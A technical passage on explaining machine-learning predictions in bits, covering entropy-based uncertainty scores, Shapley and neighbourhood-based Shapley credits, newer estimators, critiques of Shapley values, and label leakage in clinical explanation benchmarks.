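Sometimes a user wants to explain the uncertainty itself. A bank might ask why its model is unsure about one loan applicant, so that it can collect the missing information. Watson and colleagues propose the two entropy scores introduced earlier for such questions: the average entropy of the full predictions and the entropy of the subset prediction. The second can have a plus or minus sign, depending on whether the user wants to credit features for adding or removing uncertainty.

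In the two-clue example, the average entropy is 0.258 bits with no clues or with one, because either clue alone leaves the same 18% chance of a conflict. With both clues, the entropy falls to 0.095 bits if they agree and rises to 1 bit if they conflict. Conflicting clues thus add 0.742 bits of uncertainty compared with the average input. Their total code-length score is zero, because the prediction equals the base rate.

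For one clue, the entropy of the subset prediction is 0.469 bits, which is 0.211 bits more than the average entropy. The difference is the average information the missing clue would provide. Watson and colleagues prove that the two entropy scores always differ by the information in the unknown features.

They motivate these scores with the bell curve described earlier, which has mean X and standard deviation Z. When both features are known, the entropy of the outcome is log₂ Z + 2.05 bits. For continuous outcomes this number can be negative, but differences still have the usual meaning. Halving Z lowers the entropy by one bit, while X does not appear in the formula. The average entropy therefore gives all the credit to Z, the feature that gets none when we explain only the best guess. The entropy of the subset prediction also gives credit to X, because the prediction is more spread out when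 the mean is unknown.

In their experiments, Watson and colleagues always use the average entropy or a substitute for it. One experiment tests whether the method can separate features that affect the mean from features that affect the variance. They adapted a standard benchmark by the statistician Jerome Friedman, with ten features that take random values between 0 and 1. The last five determine the mean of the outcome through this formula:

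10 sin(πX₆X₇) + 20(X₈ − 0.5)² + 10X₉ + 5X₁₀

The standard deviation comes from applying the same formula to features 1 to 5, adding random noise, and rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. A good method should attribute the mean to features 6 to 10 and the variance to features 1 to 5.

The researchers trained a model of 100 decision trees on 2,000 examples to predict the outcome, and a second such model to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the second model's output is a reasonable substitute for entropy. They then calculated Shapley values for both models on 1,000 new examples, estimated a range for each feature that should contain 90% of its Shapley values on new inputs, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

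| Model | Features that matter | Features that should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Narrowest range: −1.279 to 2.293 (X₈) | All ranges within −0.150 to 0.127 |
| Variance | Narrowest range: −0.227 to 0.302 (X₃) | All ranges within −0.052 to 0.129 |

The method separated the two groups in both models, although the gap was much smaller for the variance. Between 89.5% and 90.4% of new values fell inside the estimated ranges, close to the 90% target. In a harder version with 5,000 training examples, the researchers deleted up to half the feature values at random. They then ranked the features by the size of their Shapley values for the variance. With half the data missing, a feature that mattered ranked above one that didn't about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

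This is good evidence that the method can find the sources of variance in favourable conditions, since the features were independent and none affected both the mean and the variance. Real data sets rarely have either property. The researchers also didn't calculate the entropy of the subset prediction or the code-length score, so the experiment doesn't test either one.

Watson and colleagues also tried the method on real film reviews, which often contain conflicting clues. In one review with an uncertain prediction, the method highlighted the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". In another test, they added a little random noise to one feature in the test data of four standard data sets, including one on breast cancer and one on diabetes. The noise made the model's predictions more uncertain, and the altered feature received unusually large positive or negative credits.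 This could help engineers find a faulty sensor or a change in how someone records the data.

Entropy scores are less useful when a model chooses between only two classes. The entropy then depends only on the probability of the more likely class, so an explanation of the entropy largely repeats an explanation of that probability. In image tests by Watson and colleagues, the two explanations were closely related for pairs of handwritten digits, but less so for all ten digits.

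Koenen and colleagues extended the average entropy to forecasts with several outputs, such as the temperature at each hour of the next day. They tested it on an artificial forecast with four outputs and four features. A feature that affected only the means received zero credit throughout. Another feature affected only the correlation between the outputs, which made the later outputs much easier to predict from the earlier ones. It also received zero credit when they scored each output's entropy separately. A score based on the joint entropy of all four outputs captures this effect, because correlated outputs take fewer bits to encode together than separately.

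Explaining uncertainty has since become its own research area, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes several approaches that don't use entropy. One adds a variance-predicting output to a trained model, then applies an ordinary importance method to that output. Another explains each model in an ensemble separately and measures how much the explanations vary. Its developers tested it by replacing the highest-scoring features with fixed baseline values and tracking how the uncertainty changed.

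## Dividing the bits among single features

A code-length score belongs to a whole subset of features, but users usually want a number for each word or pixel. Scoring each feature on its own doesn't work for the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" saves no bits by itself, as explained earlier, but it reverses the meaning of "heartwarming". Suppose "heartwarming" alone gives a code length of 3.10 bits, as before, and "not heartwarming" gives "negative" a probability of 0.8, for a code length of 0.46 bits. Adding "not" to "heartwarming" then saves 2.64 bits.

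### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The number of bits that feature j saves when it joins a subset S is its marginal contribution to S:

Δ(j, S) = v_x(S ∪ {j}) − v_x(S)

A feature has a different marginal contribution to each subset. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, combines them into one weighted average:

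φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] Δ(j, S)

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) interprets the weight of S as the probability that exactly the features in S come before j when features are added one at a time in random order. A feature's credit is therefore the average number of bits it saves when it is added.

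Each subset size gets the same total weight. In the nine-word review, the contribution of "not" to the empty set has a weight of 1/9. Its contributions to the 70 subsets containing four of the other eight words also have a total weight of 1/9.

We can divide the bits saved by "not heartwarming" between its two words. If "not" is added first, it saves nothing, and "heartwarming" then saves 0.54 bits. If "heartwarming" is added first, it makes the code 2.10 bits longer, and "not" then saves 2.64 bits. Averaging over the two orders gives credits of 1.32 bits for "not" and −0.78 bits for "heartwarming", which sum to the 0.54 bits that the phrase saves.

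Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the credits sum to the score with all features minus the score with none.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal credit.
- **Dummy:** a feature that contributes nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one score is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.

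Chen and colleagues justify the Shapley value with a shorter list of axioms: efficiency (which they confusingly call "additivity"), symmetry and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every subset in one model as in another, it gets at least as much credit in the first model.

### Credits for the two bits and the two clues

With only two features, the credit is the average of what a feature saves when it arrives first and what it saves when it arrives second. The subset scores from the AND and two-clue examples give these credits:

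| Input | Feature | Bits saved if first | Bits saved if second | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND at (1, 1) | a or b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND at (1, 0) | a | −0.585 | 0 | −0.29 |
| AND at (1, 0) | b | 0.415 | 1 | 0.71 |
| AND at (0, 0) | a or b | 0.415 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Clues agree | A or B | 0.809 | 0.096 | 0.45 |
| Clues conflict | A or B | −0.737 | 0.737 | 0 |

At (1, 0), bit a gets negative credit because it misleads a receiver who learns it first and adds nothing for one who already knows b. Bit b gets more than the total of 0.415 bits because it corrects the receiver's expectation when a is learned first. At (0, 0), either bit alone determines the output, so the two share the credit. Averaged over all four inputs, each bit gets 0.406 bits.

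The conflicting clues both get zero credit, although each is right 90% of the time. A feature unrelated to the output would also get zero. This result follows from symmetry and efficiency alone. The clues contribute equally, so each must get half of the total, which is zero because the full prediction equals the base rate. The score of −1.737 for a single clue distinguished conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, but it doesn't affect the credits.

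### The total credit, and what a zero contribution means

Negative cross-entropy and negative KL divergence differ only by the entropy of the full prediction, which does not depend on the subset. A feature therefore makes the same marginal contribution to any given subset under either score. Shapley values are weighted averages of these contributions, so Watson and colleagues conclude that both scores give the same Shapley values.

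In any order of arrival, the marginal contributions add up to the bits that all the features save together, because each intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Averaging over orders doesn't change this sum, so the credits have the same total:

Σ φ(j) = KL( P(·|x) ‖ P(Y) )

This is 0.905 bits when the clues agree and zero when they conflict. Its average over all inputs is the mutual information between the input and the output, which is 0.742 bits for the two clues.

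Watson and colleagues prove that feature j's marginal contribution to a subset S is zero at every possible input if and only if the output is independent of j given the features in S. The "only if" half holds because the marginal contribution, averaged over all inputs, equals an average of KL divergences from the subset prediction with j to the one without it. That average is zero only if the two predictions always match.

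A feature can contribute zero bits at a single input even if the model uses it. In the AND example, feature a contributes nothing at (1, 0) once the receiver knows that b = 0, because the output is 0 whatever a is. At (1, 1), adding a to the same subset, {b}, contributes a full bit. A zero at one input can also come from the exact cancellation between classes described earlier.

None of these results covers a zero Shapley value. The conflicting clues have marginal contributions of −0.737 and 0.737, which cancel out when averaged. Watson and colleagues concede that averaging over subsets "muddies the waters somewhat".

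### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Exact credits require a score for every subset, which means 512 scores for a nine-word review and more than a trillion for a 40-word sentence. Chen and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that a feature interacts mostly with the features near it.

Dividing the bits starts with arranging the features in a graph. Words form a line, with an edge between each word and the next, and pixels form a grid. The distance between two features is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The k-neighbourhood N_k(i) contains every feature within distance k of feature i, including i itself. In a text containing "is not heartwarming", N_1 for "not" contains those three words.

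L-Shapley, where L stands for "local", calculates the Shapley value of feature i as though its neighbourhood were the whole input:

φ̂_k(i) = (1/n) Σ [ 1 / C(n−1, |T|−1) ] ( v_x(T) − v_x(T without i) )

Here n is the size of N_k(i), and the sum runs over all subsets T of N_k(i) that contain i. C(n−1, |T|−1) is the number of such subsets with the same size as T. In the formula, the receiver never gets the distant words, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as changing only the nearby words.

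On a line, a neighbourhood has up to 2k + 1 words and so up to 2^(2k+1) subsets. Half of these also lie within the previous word's neighbourhood, so scoring all d words takes about 2^(2k) × d model evaluations. This is 4d for k = 1 and 16d for k = 2. On a grid, the number is 2^(4k²) × d, or 16d for k = 1 and 65,536d for k = 2.

C-Shapley, where C stands for "connected", also drops subsets with gaps. To credit "not", L-Shapley with k = 2 would evaluate "It not heartwarming", which rarely occurs in real text. Chen and colleagues argue that what "not" adds there is close to what it adds to "heartwarming" alone. C-Shapley therefore considers only connected subsets U, which in a text are unbroken runs of words:

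φ̃_k(i) = Σ [ 2 / ( (|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U| ) ] ( v_x(U) − v_x(U without i) )

When the features form a line, the number of evaluations grows only with k² × d. The weights come from the Myerson value, a version of the Shapley value for players who can cooperate only through the links of a graph. The weight of U is the probability that, in a random order of arrival, i arrives after the rest of U but before the two words adjacent to U.

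These weights sum to 1 only if the runs can be any length. For k = 1 they are 1/3 for the word alone, 1/12 for each two-word run and 1/30 for the three-word run, a total of 8/15. If one word in a long review carried all the information, the formula would give it just over half of the bits it should get. Runs that reach the edge of the neighbourhood need larger weights, because fewer neighbours are left to arrive.

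Chen and colleagues bound the error of both methods. They measure dependence by the absolute mutual information, which is the average absolute value of log₂( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ). For L-Shapley, they assume that once some of the nearby words are known, the distant words have an absolute mutual information of at most ε with word i, whether or not the class is also known. Both cases matter because, by Bayes' rule, the bits saved by word i depend on how probable the word is with and without knowledge of the class. Under this assumption, L-Shapley differs from the exact credit by at most 4ε on average.

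The bound for C-Shapley is 6ε, under the additional assumption that, given the rest of a run containing word i, this dependence between word i and words that don't touch the run is also at most ε. Both bounds apply to the average error over inputs, so the error for a particular review can be larger.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy when evidence for the same class is spread across a document. Suppose clues A and B are at opposite ends of a long review. They are independent once the class is known, but without it their absolute mutual information is 0.85 bits, because each clue helps to predict the other. The bound is 3.4 bits, far more than any of the credits. L-Shapley would give clue A 0.81 bits when the clues agree and −0.74 when they conflict, while the exact credits are 0.45 and 0. The average error is 0.43 bits.

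### Experiments with text and images

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on three text data sets: IMDB film reviews, AG News articles and Yahoo! Answers questions. They compared these methods with LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and with SampleShapley and KernelSHAP, which estimate Shapley values from random samples. Every method could evaluate the model 4d times, where d is the number of words. This is just enough for L-Shapley with k = 1. The researchers used a version of C-Shapley that finds the credits by regression, and the 4d evaluations covered all runs of up to four consecutive words.

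All the methods explained the class-specific score (the log probability of the model's top class) and replaced missing features with a reference point. The experiments therefore test the neighbourhood shortcuts but not the expected code length of the full prediction.

The researchers masked the words that a method ranked highest and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). A larger fall suggests that the method found words the model relies on.

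L-Shapley did best on the film reviews, with C-Shapley, LIME and KernelSHAP slightly behind. L-Shapley and C-Shapley tied for best on the news articles. On Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and L-Shapley did poorly. The model for that data set was a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned longer phrases than a three-word neighbourhood can capture.

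They also tested C-Shapley on images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, again with 4d evaluations. C-Shapley did better than the sampling methods on both. L-Shapley would have needed four times as many evaluations even with k = 1.

The masking test replaces words with the same padding that the methods use to calculate their scores, so it can't show whether padding is a good substitute for a missing word. It also measures how well the credits rank the words, but not how close they are to the exact Shapley values.

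The version presented at ICLR added a test in which crowdworkers judged the sentiment of 200 reviews from the full text, the ten highest-ranked words, or the text with the important words masked. C-Shapley's words led to the most accurate and confident judgements. L-Shapley had to mask the fewest words to make people's judgements worse. This shows that the selected words are meaningful to readers, but not that they have much effect on the model.

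### Newer ways to estimate Shapley values

Since then, most progress has come from general estimators, which work for any score and don't need a graph. Many of them build on KernelSHAP, which approximates the score of each subset by a constant plus one number for each feature in the subset. If the fit includes all subsets with suitable weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits them to a random sample of subsets, and LeverageSHAP (2025) chooses the sample more carefully. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for neural networks on data sets where this was previously infeasible, and confirmed that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP.

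Researchers had known for years that estimates improve if every sampled subset is paired with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explained why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any score is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we swap a subset for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The even part has no effect on the Shapley value, because a feature's contribution to it in any order of arrival cancels its contribution in the reverse order. Pairing removes the even part from the calculation.

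The score for the conflicting clues is purely even. The empty set and the full set both score −1, and each clue alone scores −1.737, so the odd part is zero everywhere. Both clues therefore get a Shapley value of zero, which doesn't reflect the pattern that revealed the conflict.

Fumagalli and colleagues built an estimator, OddSHAP, that fits only the odd part and includes interactions among features. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, using about 100 evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features. On a task with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the next best method and 0.75 for LeverageSHAP. On each of the four tasks with 30 or fewer features, another method was more accurate.

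Most estimators fix in advance which subsets to evaluate and distinguish them only by size. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new pair of subsets based on the results so far. It maintains a statistical model of the untested scores and selects the pair expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the credits. An earlier method of this kind could take hours or days, and ShapleyOG cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. For the same total running time, it is on average more accurate than estimators with a fixed plan if each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For faster models, the extra computation may not be worth it.

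Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the credits directly. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, trained one on rough KernelSHAP estimates for images divided into 196 patches. Its predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP estimates made with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the training estimates used about a tenth as many. Random errors in the training estimates largely average out, but the network learns any systematic error.

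These methods make it practical to calculate credits for inputs where this was impractical in 2018, including some with long-range interactions that L-Shapley would miss. But they all estimate the same average, so they don't solve the problem if that average is the wrong thing to calculate.

### Does the average answer a useful question?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that averaging a feature's marginal contributions usually doesn't give people the explanation they want. Each marginal contribution measures something specific, such as how much "not" helps a receiver who already knows "heartwarming". People who ask for an explanation tend to have one such contrast in mind, and an average over all possible contrasts may not be informative about any of them.

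In one example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that the temperature is the better explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Code-length credits can favor a mutation instead. Suppose that 90% of beetles live at this temperature, half have each mutation, and all three facts are independent. For a long-winged beetle with only the first mutation, the temperature gets log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits and the mutation gets 0.71. The temperature gets less credit, even though it is necessary, because a receiver would already expect it.

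A second problem is that credits depend on what counts as a feature. Suppose a data set contains clue B twice, in two columns that always match. The copy gives the receiver no new information, but when the clues agree, clue A's credit falls from 0.45 to 0.33 bits, while the two copies of B get 0.29 each, or 0.57 together. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different conclusions because one included a redundant column.

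Credits are also a poor guide to whether changing a feature would raise the score. In another of their examples, a model gives people the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and because the average score is 0, the feature gets a credit of 2. Raising x further would lower the score, which is already at its maximum.

User studies give some support to these worries. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, and trusted it too much. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Neither study tested credits measured in bits.

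Some of the mathematical objections are weaker for code lengths. Kumar and colleagues criticise the additivity axiom because the sum of two games usually has no clear meaning, but the sum of two code lengths is the number of bits needed to send both messages. Kumar et al. also show that if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same credit, however large its value. With code lengths, the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so features can get different credit. For example, if a and b are independent, and a is 1 for 90% of inputs and b for 10%, then AND at (1, 1) credits 0.15 bits to a and 3.32 bits to b.

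Verdinelli and Wasserman ask in *Feature Importance* (2023) what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the complaint that Shapley values don't correspond to anything tangible. A code-length credit of 7.2 means that the feature saves 7.2 bits on average if the receiver learns the features in random order. But real receivers rarely learn features that way, so this definition doesn't make the number useful.

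Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a strict logical test, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They show that irrelevant features can get non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones can get zero. For AND at (1, 0), for example, b = 0 guarantees the output by itself, so a is irrelevant, yet a gets −0.29 bits.

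One defence of Shapley values is that they and logical relevance measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva reply that users would still be misled, since Shapley values became popular partly through the claim that a feature without influence gets zero. The defence works for a at (1, 0) if the user knows what the credit measures, because learning a = 1 does mislead a receiver who doesn't know b. But a user who reads −0.29 as "a pushed the model away from its answer" would be wrong.

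*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) lists three other rules, which avoid the averaging: what a feature contributes on its own, what the full set loses without it, and its largest contribution to any subset. With two features, the first two rules give the "if first" and "if second" columns of the credits table, and the third gives the larger of the two values. The third rule gives each conflicting clue 0.737 bits, which correctly reflects that both are strong evidence.

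The features' largest contributions don't sum to the total. They also have no consistent relationship to importance across a whole data set, because the average of many maximums generally differs from the maximum of the averages. Shapley values don't have this problem, since averaging a feature's credits over all inputs gives the same result as calculating its credit from the average scores.

Another reply is to keep the requirement that the credits sum to the total but restrict the orders. Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If the second copy of clue B is an effect of the first, it gets zero and the first copy gets the full 0.57 bits. Clue A still gets only 0.33 bits, so the redundant column continues to affect its credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the results also depend heavily on how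 much the user knows about the causes. Text has a natural order that requires no causal knowledge, the order in which people read it. Each word's credit then has a definite meaning, the number of bits the word saves when a reader reaches it, and the credits still sum to KL( P(·|x) ‖ P(Y) ).

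## Which output is encoded: the whole prediction, the top class or the true label

In the code-length score, the sender draws a class at random from the full prediction. We can keep the receiver and the code the same but have the sender transmit something else, such as the class the model ranks first. The general form is

v_x(S) = Σ w(y) log₂ P(y|x_S)

where w(y) is the probability that the sender transmits class y. Three choices of w are common, and they answer different questions:

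| What the sender transmits | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A class drawn from the full prediction | Σ P(y\|x) log₂ P(y\|x_S) | How much of the model's prediction could a receiver work out from S? |
| The model's top class, ŷ | log₂ P(ŷ\|x_S) | How strongly does S support the class the model chose? |
| The true label, y | log₂ P(y\|x_S) | How much does S help the model get this case right? |

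Chen and colleagues define the class-specific score alongside the code-length score, for users who care about the predicted class rather than the whole distribution. They replace the full prediction with a distribution that gives the top class a probability of 1. The same formula works for any other class a user chooses.

The code-length score is the average of the class-specific scores, weighted by the probability the full prediction gives each class. Shapley values preserve weighted averages, so each feature's credit under the code-length score is the same weighted average of its class-specific credits. The first two rows of the table give the same score when the full prediction is certain and differ most when the model is unsure.

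### Conflicting clues, one class at a time

Suppose clue A points to class 1, clue B points to class 2, and each is right 90% of the time. The full prediction is then 50/50, and both code-length credits are zero. If the sender instead always transmits class 1, the message takes 1 bit when the receiver has no clues, 0.152 bits with clue A, 3.322 bits with clue B, and 1 bit with both.

Clue A saves 0.848 bits if it arrives first and 2.322 bits if it arrives second, so its credit is the average, 1.585 bits. Clue B's credit is −1.585 bits. If the sender transmits class 2 instead, the two credits switch signs.

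| Clues | What the sender transmits | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A class drawn from the full prediction | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | Class 1, which A supports | 1.585 | −1.585 |
| Conflict | Class 2, which B supports | −1.585 | 1.585 |
| Agree | A class drawn from the full prediction | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Agree | The class both clues support | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Agree | The other class | −2.68 | −2.68 |

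The class-specific credits show the conflict, which cancels out in the code-length credits. They also show how strong the evidence is. Clue A's credits for the two classes differ by 3.17 bits, or log₂ 9, which is how far a 90% reliable clue moves the log-odds.

When the clues agree, the credits for the top class are close to the code-length credits, because the model gives that class a probability of 98.8%. But the code-length credits don't show which class a clue supports. The 0.45 bits for clue A mean only that it helps to predict the model's output.

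The top class is an unstable choice when the prediction is close. At exactly 50/50 there are two top classes, and the definition by Chen and colleagues gives both a probability of 1, which isn't a valid distribution. If one clue were slightly more reliable, the tie would break, and clue A would get about 1.585 bits or −1.585 depending on which class won. Two nearly identical inputs could therefore get opposite explanations, while their code-length credits would both stay near zero.

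The complete set of features also no longer has the highest score. For class 1, clue A alone scores −0.152 and both clues together score −1, so a search for the best subset would leave out clue B. The total credit for the class the model chose can also be negative. If that class has a base rate of 99% and the full prediction gives it 60%, the features together get −0.72 bits.

### The true label: LossSHAP and SAGE

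Developers who want to know why a model makes mistakes need a score that uses the true labels. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a fast way to calculate Shapley values for models built from decision trees, with an option to explain the model's loss instead of its output. This use of Shapley values is now known as LossSHAP. If the loss is log loss, the quantity being explained is the code length of the true label.

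For one input, the LossSHAP credits sum to log₂( P(y|x) / P(y) ), where y is the true label. The sum is positive if the features raised the model's probability for the true label and negative if they lowered it. When two clues conflict, the correct one gets 1.585 bits and the other gets −1.585. Unlike the other two scores, LossSHAP therefore shows which clue pointed to the wrong label.

The drawback of using the true label is that someone has to know it. Watson and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where a person may see an advert today and buy the product next week. An engineer who wants to check quickly whether the incoming data has changed can't wait for those labels. The code-length score can be computed without labels because it averages over the classes using the model's probabilities.

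*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) extended the idea from one input to a whole data set. Its method, SAGE, scores a subset of features by how much it reduces the model's average loss compared with the base-rate prediction, then uses the Shapley value to divide that reduction among the features. SAGE values equal LossSHAP credits averaged over all inputs and labels, but calculating them directly takes 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations.

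With log loss and an optimal model, SAGE measures mutual information. An optimal model's full prediction is the true probability of each label given x. Averaging these predictions over the unknown features gives the true probability of each label given x_S. The average code length of the label is then H(Y|X_S), compared with H(Y) for a receiver who knows nothing, so the reduction is

H(Y) − H(Y|X_S) = I(Y; X_S)

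Adding feature i to S increases this by the mutual information between i and the label given S, which is never negative. So a feature's SAGE value can't be negative if the model is optimal, although its credit for a single input can be. In the two-clue example, one clue provides 0.531 bits and both provide 0.742, so each clue has a SAGE value of 0.371 bits. Each clue's code-length credit has the same average, since it is 0.45 bits for the 82% of inputs where the clues agree and zero for the rest.

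The averages differ if the model's probabilities are wrong. For example, film reviews that get 0.93 for "negative" might be negative only 80% of the time. If the classes are balanced, the code-length credits for each of these reviews add up to 0.63 bits. With true labels, the average total is only 0.8 × 0.895 − 0.2 × 2.837 = 0.15 bits. A model that correctly gave these reviews 0.8 would save 0.28 bits, so overconfidence loses almost half of the possible saving. The code-length score can't detect this because it is calculated as if the model's own probabilities were correct.

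Covert and colleagues show how this helps with debugging. In data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, they corrupted one feature at a time in the test set, for example by shifting the month by one or recording call durations in seconds instead of minutes. The model became less accurate, and the corrupted feature's SAGE value changed noticeably. The shifted month's SAGE value was much lower than in the original data.

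They also tested whether SAGE values predict how useful a group of features is. On five data sets, they trained new models on thousands of feature subsets and compared each model's performance with the sum of its features' SAGE values. The correlation ranged from 0.49 for images of handwritten digits to 0.99 for the bank data. SAGE had the highest correlation on three data sets and the second highest on the other two, although the best competing method was usually very close.

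### Label leakage

Many explanations show only the highest-scoring features, such as a few highlighted sentences in a patient's notes. Jethani and colleagues argue that this can mislead readers if the scores are for a single class. Features that count against the class get low scores, so readers don't see them, and the class looks more likely than it is. They call this label leakage when the class is the true label.

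In one example, a hospital's discharge summary contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" means "patient". Given the full summary, the probability that the patient will return to hospital is 55%. If the explanation omits "denies", the probability might appear to be 80%.

If the patient returns, omitting "denies" shortens the code for the true label from 0.86 to 0.32 bits, so a true-label score improves. But the omission also makes the receiver overconfident, which increases the expected code length of the full prediction from 0.99 to 1.22 bits. The code-length score is therefore better when the word is kept.

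Jethani and colleagues prove three results about this problem. They call a method "class-dependent" if its feature scores depend on which class the user asks about.

Lemma 1 states that an explanation that uses the true label can predict it better than the whole input can. The proof uses an example with two features: x₁, a random value between 0 and 1, and x₂, which is always 1/2. The probability that the label is 1 is the average of the two. The explanation shows x₁ if it supports the true label, and otherwise shows x₂, which gives no information about the label. Suppose x₁ is 0.1 and the label is 1. The full input gives the label a probability of 0.3, but x₂ alone gives it 0.5. The explanation hides contrary evidence in this way in 37.5% of cases and never gives the true label a lower probability than the full input does, so its average code length is shorter.

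**Lemma 2: An explanation chosen without the label cannot do this on average.** If the method uses only x, the features it shows are a function of x, so they cannot contain more information about the label than x does (the data processing inequality). If the reader's probabilities ignore how the method chose those features, that can only make the average code longer.

Lemma 3 shows that an explanation for the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for some inputs. The predicted class depends only on x, so Lemma 2 still applies to the average code length of the true label. But the guarantee doesn't cover the probability of the predicted class for each input. The proof uses an example with three classes, where x₁ is 1 with probability 0.8 and x₂ is a fair coin flip. Class 1 is certain if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Otherwise, it has a probability of 0.5 and the other two classes have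 0.25 each.

When both features are 0, the full prediction for class 1 is 0.5. The explanation shows only x₂ = 0, which raises the probability to 0.9 because x₁ is usually 1. Showing only x₁ = 0 reproduces the full prediction exactly. The class-specific score is higher for x₂ (−0.15 versus −1), but the code-length score is higher for x₁ (−1.5 versus −2.24).

Lemmas 1 and 3 prove only that some class-dependent methods mislead readers in some cases. They also concern which features the reader sees, not the credits themselves. Someone who sees that clue A has 1.585 bits and clue B has −1.585 knows there is evidence on both sides. The problem arises when an explanation shows clue A but omits clue B.

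Using the whole distribution doesn't always solve this. The conflicting clues both get zero code-length credit, so these scores give no basis for choosing which one to include in an explanation limited to one clue. Either clue alone would lead the reader to a 90/10 prediction, while the model's is 50/50.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) later derived the exact conditions under which a method that selects features for each input has no leakage. They showed that existing methods don't meet these conditions and proposed one that does.

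### SHAP-KL and the tests on clinical data

Jethani and colleagues recommend "distribution-aware" methods, which compare the whole subset prediction with the whole full prediction and favour subsets for which the difference is small. Their method, SHAP-KL, gives the same credits as the code-length score. It estimates the subset predictions with a surrogate model and the Shapley values with the regression used in KernelSHAP. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains a neural network to produce the credits in one step.

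They compared three distribution-aware methods with seven class-dependent ones on three clinical tasks:

- detecting a heart conduction problem called right bundle branch block in 2,163 electrocardiograms (ECGs);
- grading diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale in 2,500 retinal images;
- predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, from 584 discharge summaries.

For each method, the researchers gave a surrogate model only the highest-scoring features, increasing the share from 0% to 100%. At each step they measured the average log probability of the true label, which is the negative of the label's average code length in nats.

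When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many did better with some of the features than with all of them. This happened on all three data sets, as Lemma 1 allows. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed below the result for the full input, but each exceeded it slightly on one data set. Lemma 2 rules this out for exact probabilities, so errors in the surrogate model must be responsible. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input result by more, which suggests that leakage was the main cause in their case.

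Nobody knows the true label when a model makes a new prediction, so the comparison for the predicted class is more relevant in practice. The table gives the log probability of the true label averaged over all shares of features, where higher is better.

| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
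| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| SHAP-S | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | Class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP | Class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | Class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
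| Integrated Gradients | Class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | Class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

The distribution-aware methods did better on average for the ECGs (−0.072 against −0.100) and the retinal images (−1.625 against −1.688), and very slightly worse for the discharge summaries (−0.626 against −0.623). Scores varied widely within each group. On the retinal images, the distribution-aware group contains both the best method and the second worst. These images were evenly divided among five grades, and several methods scored below the −1.61 that comes from giving every grade equal probability.

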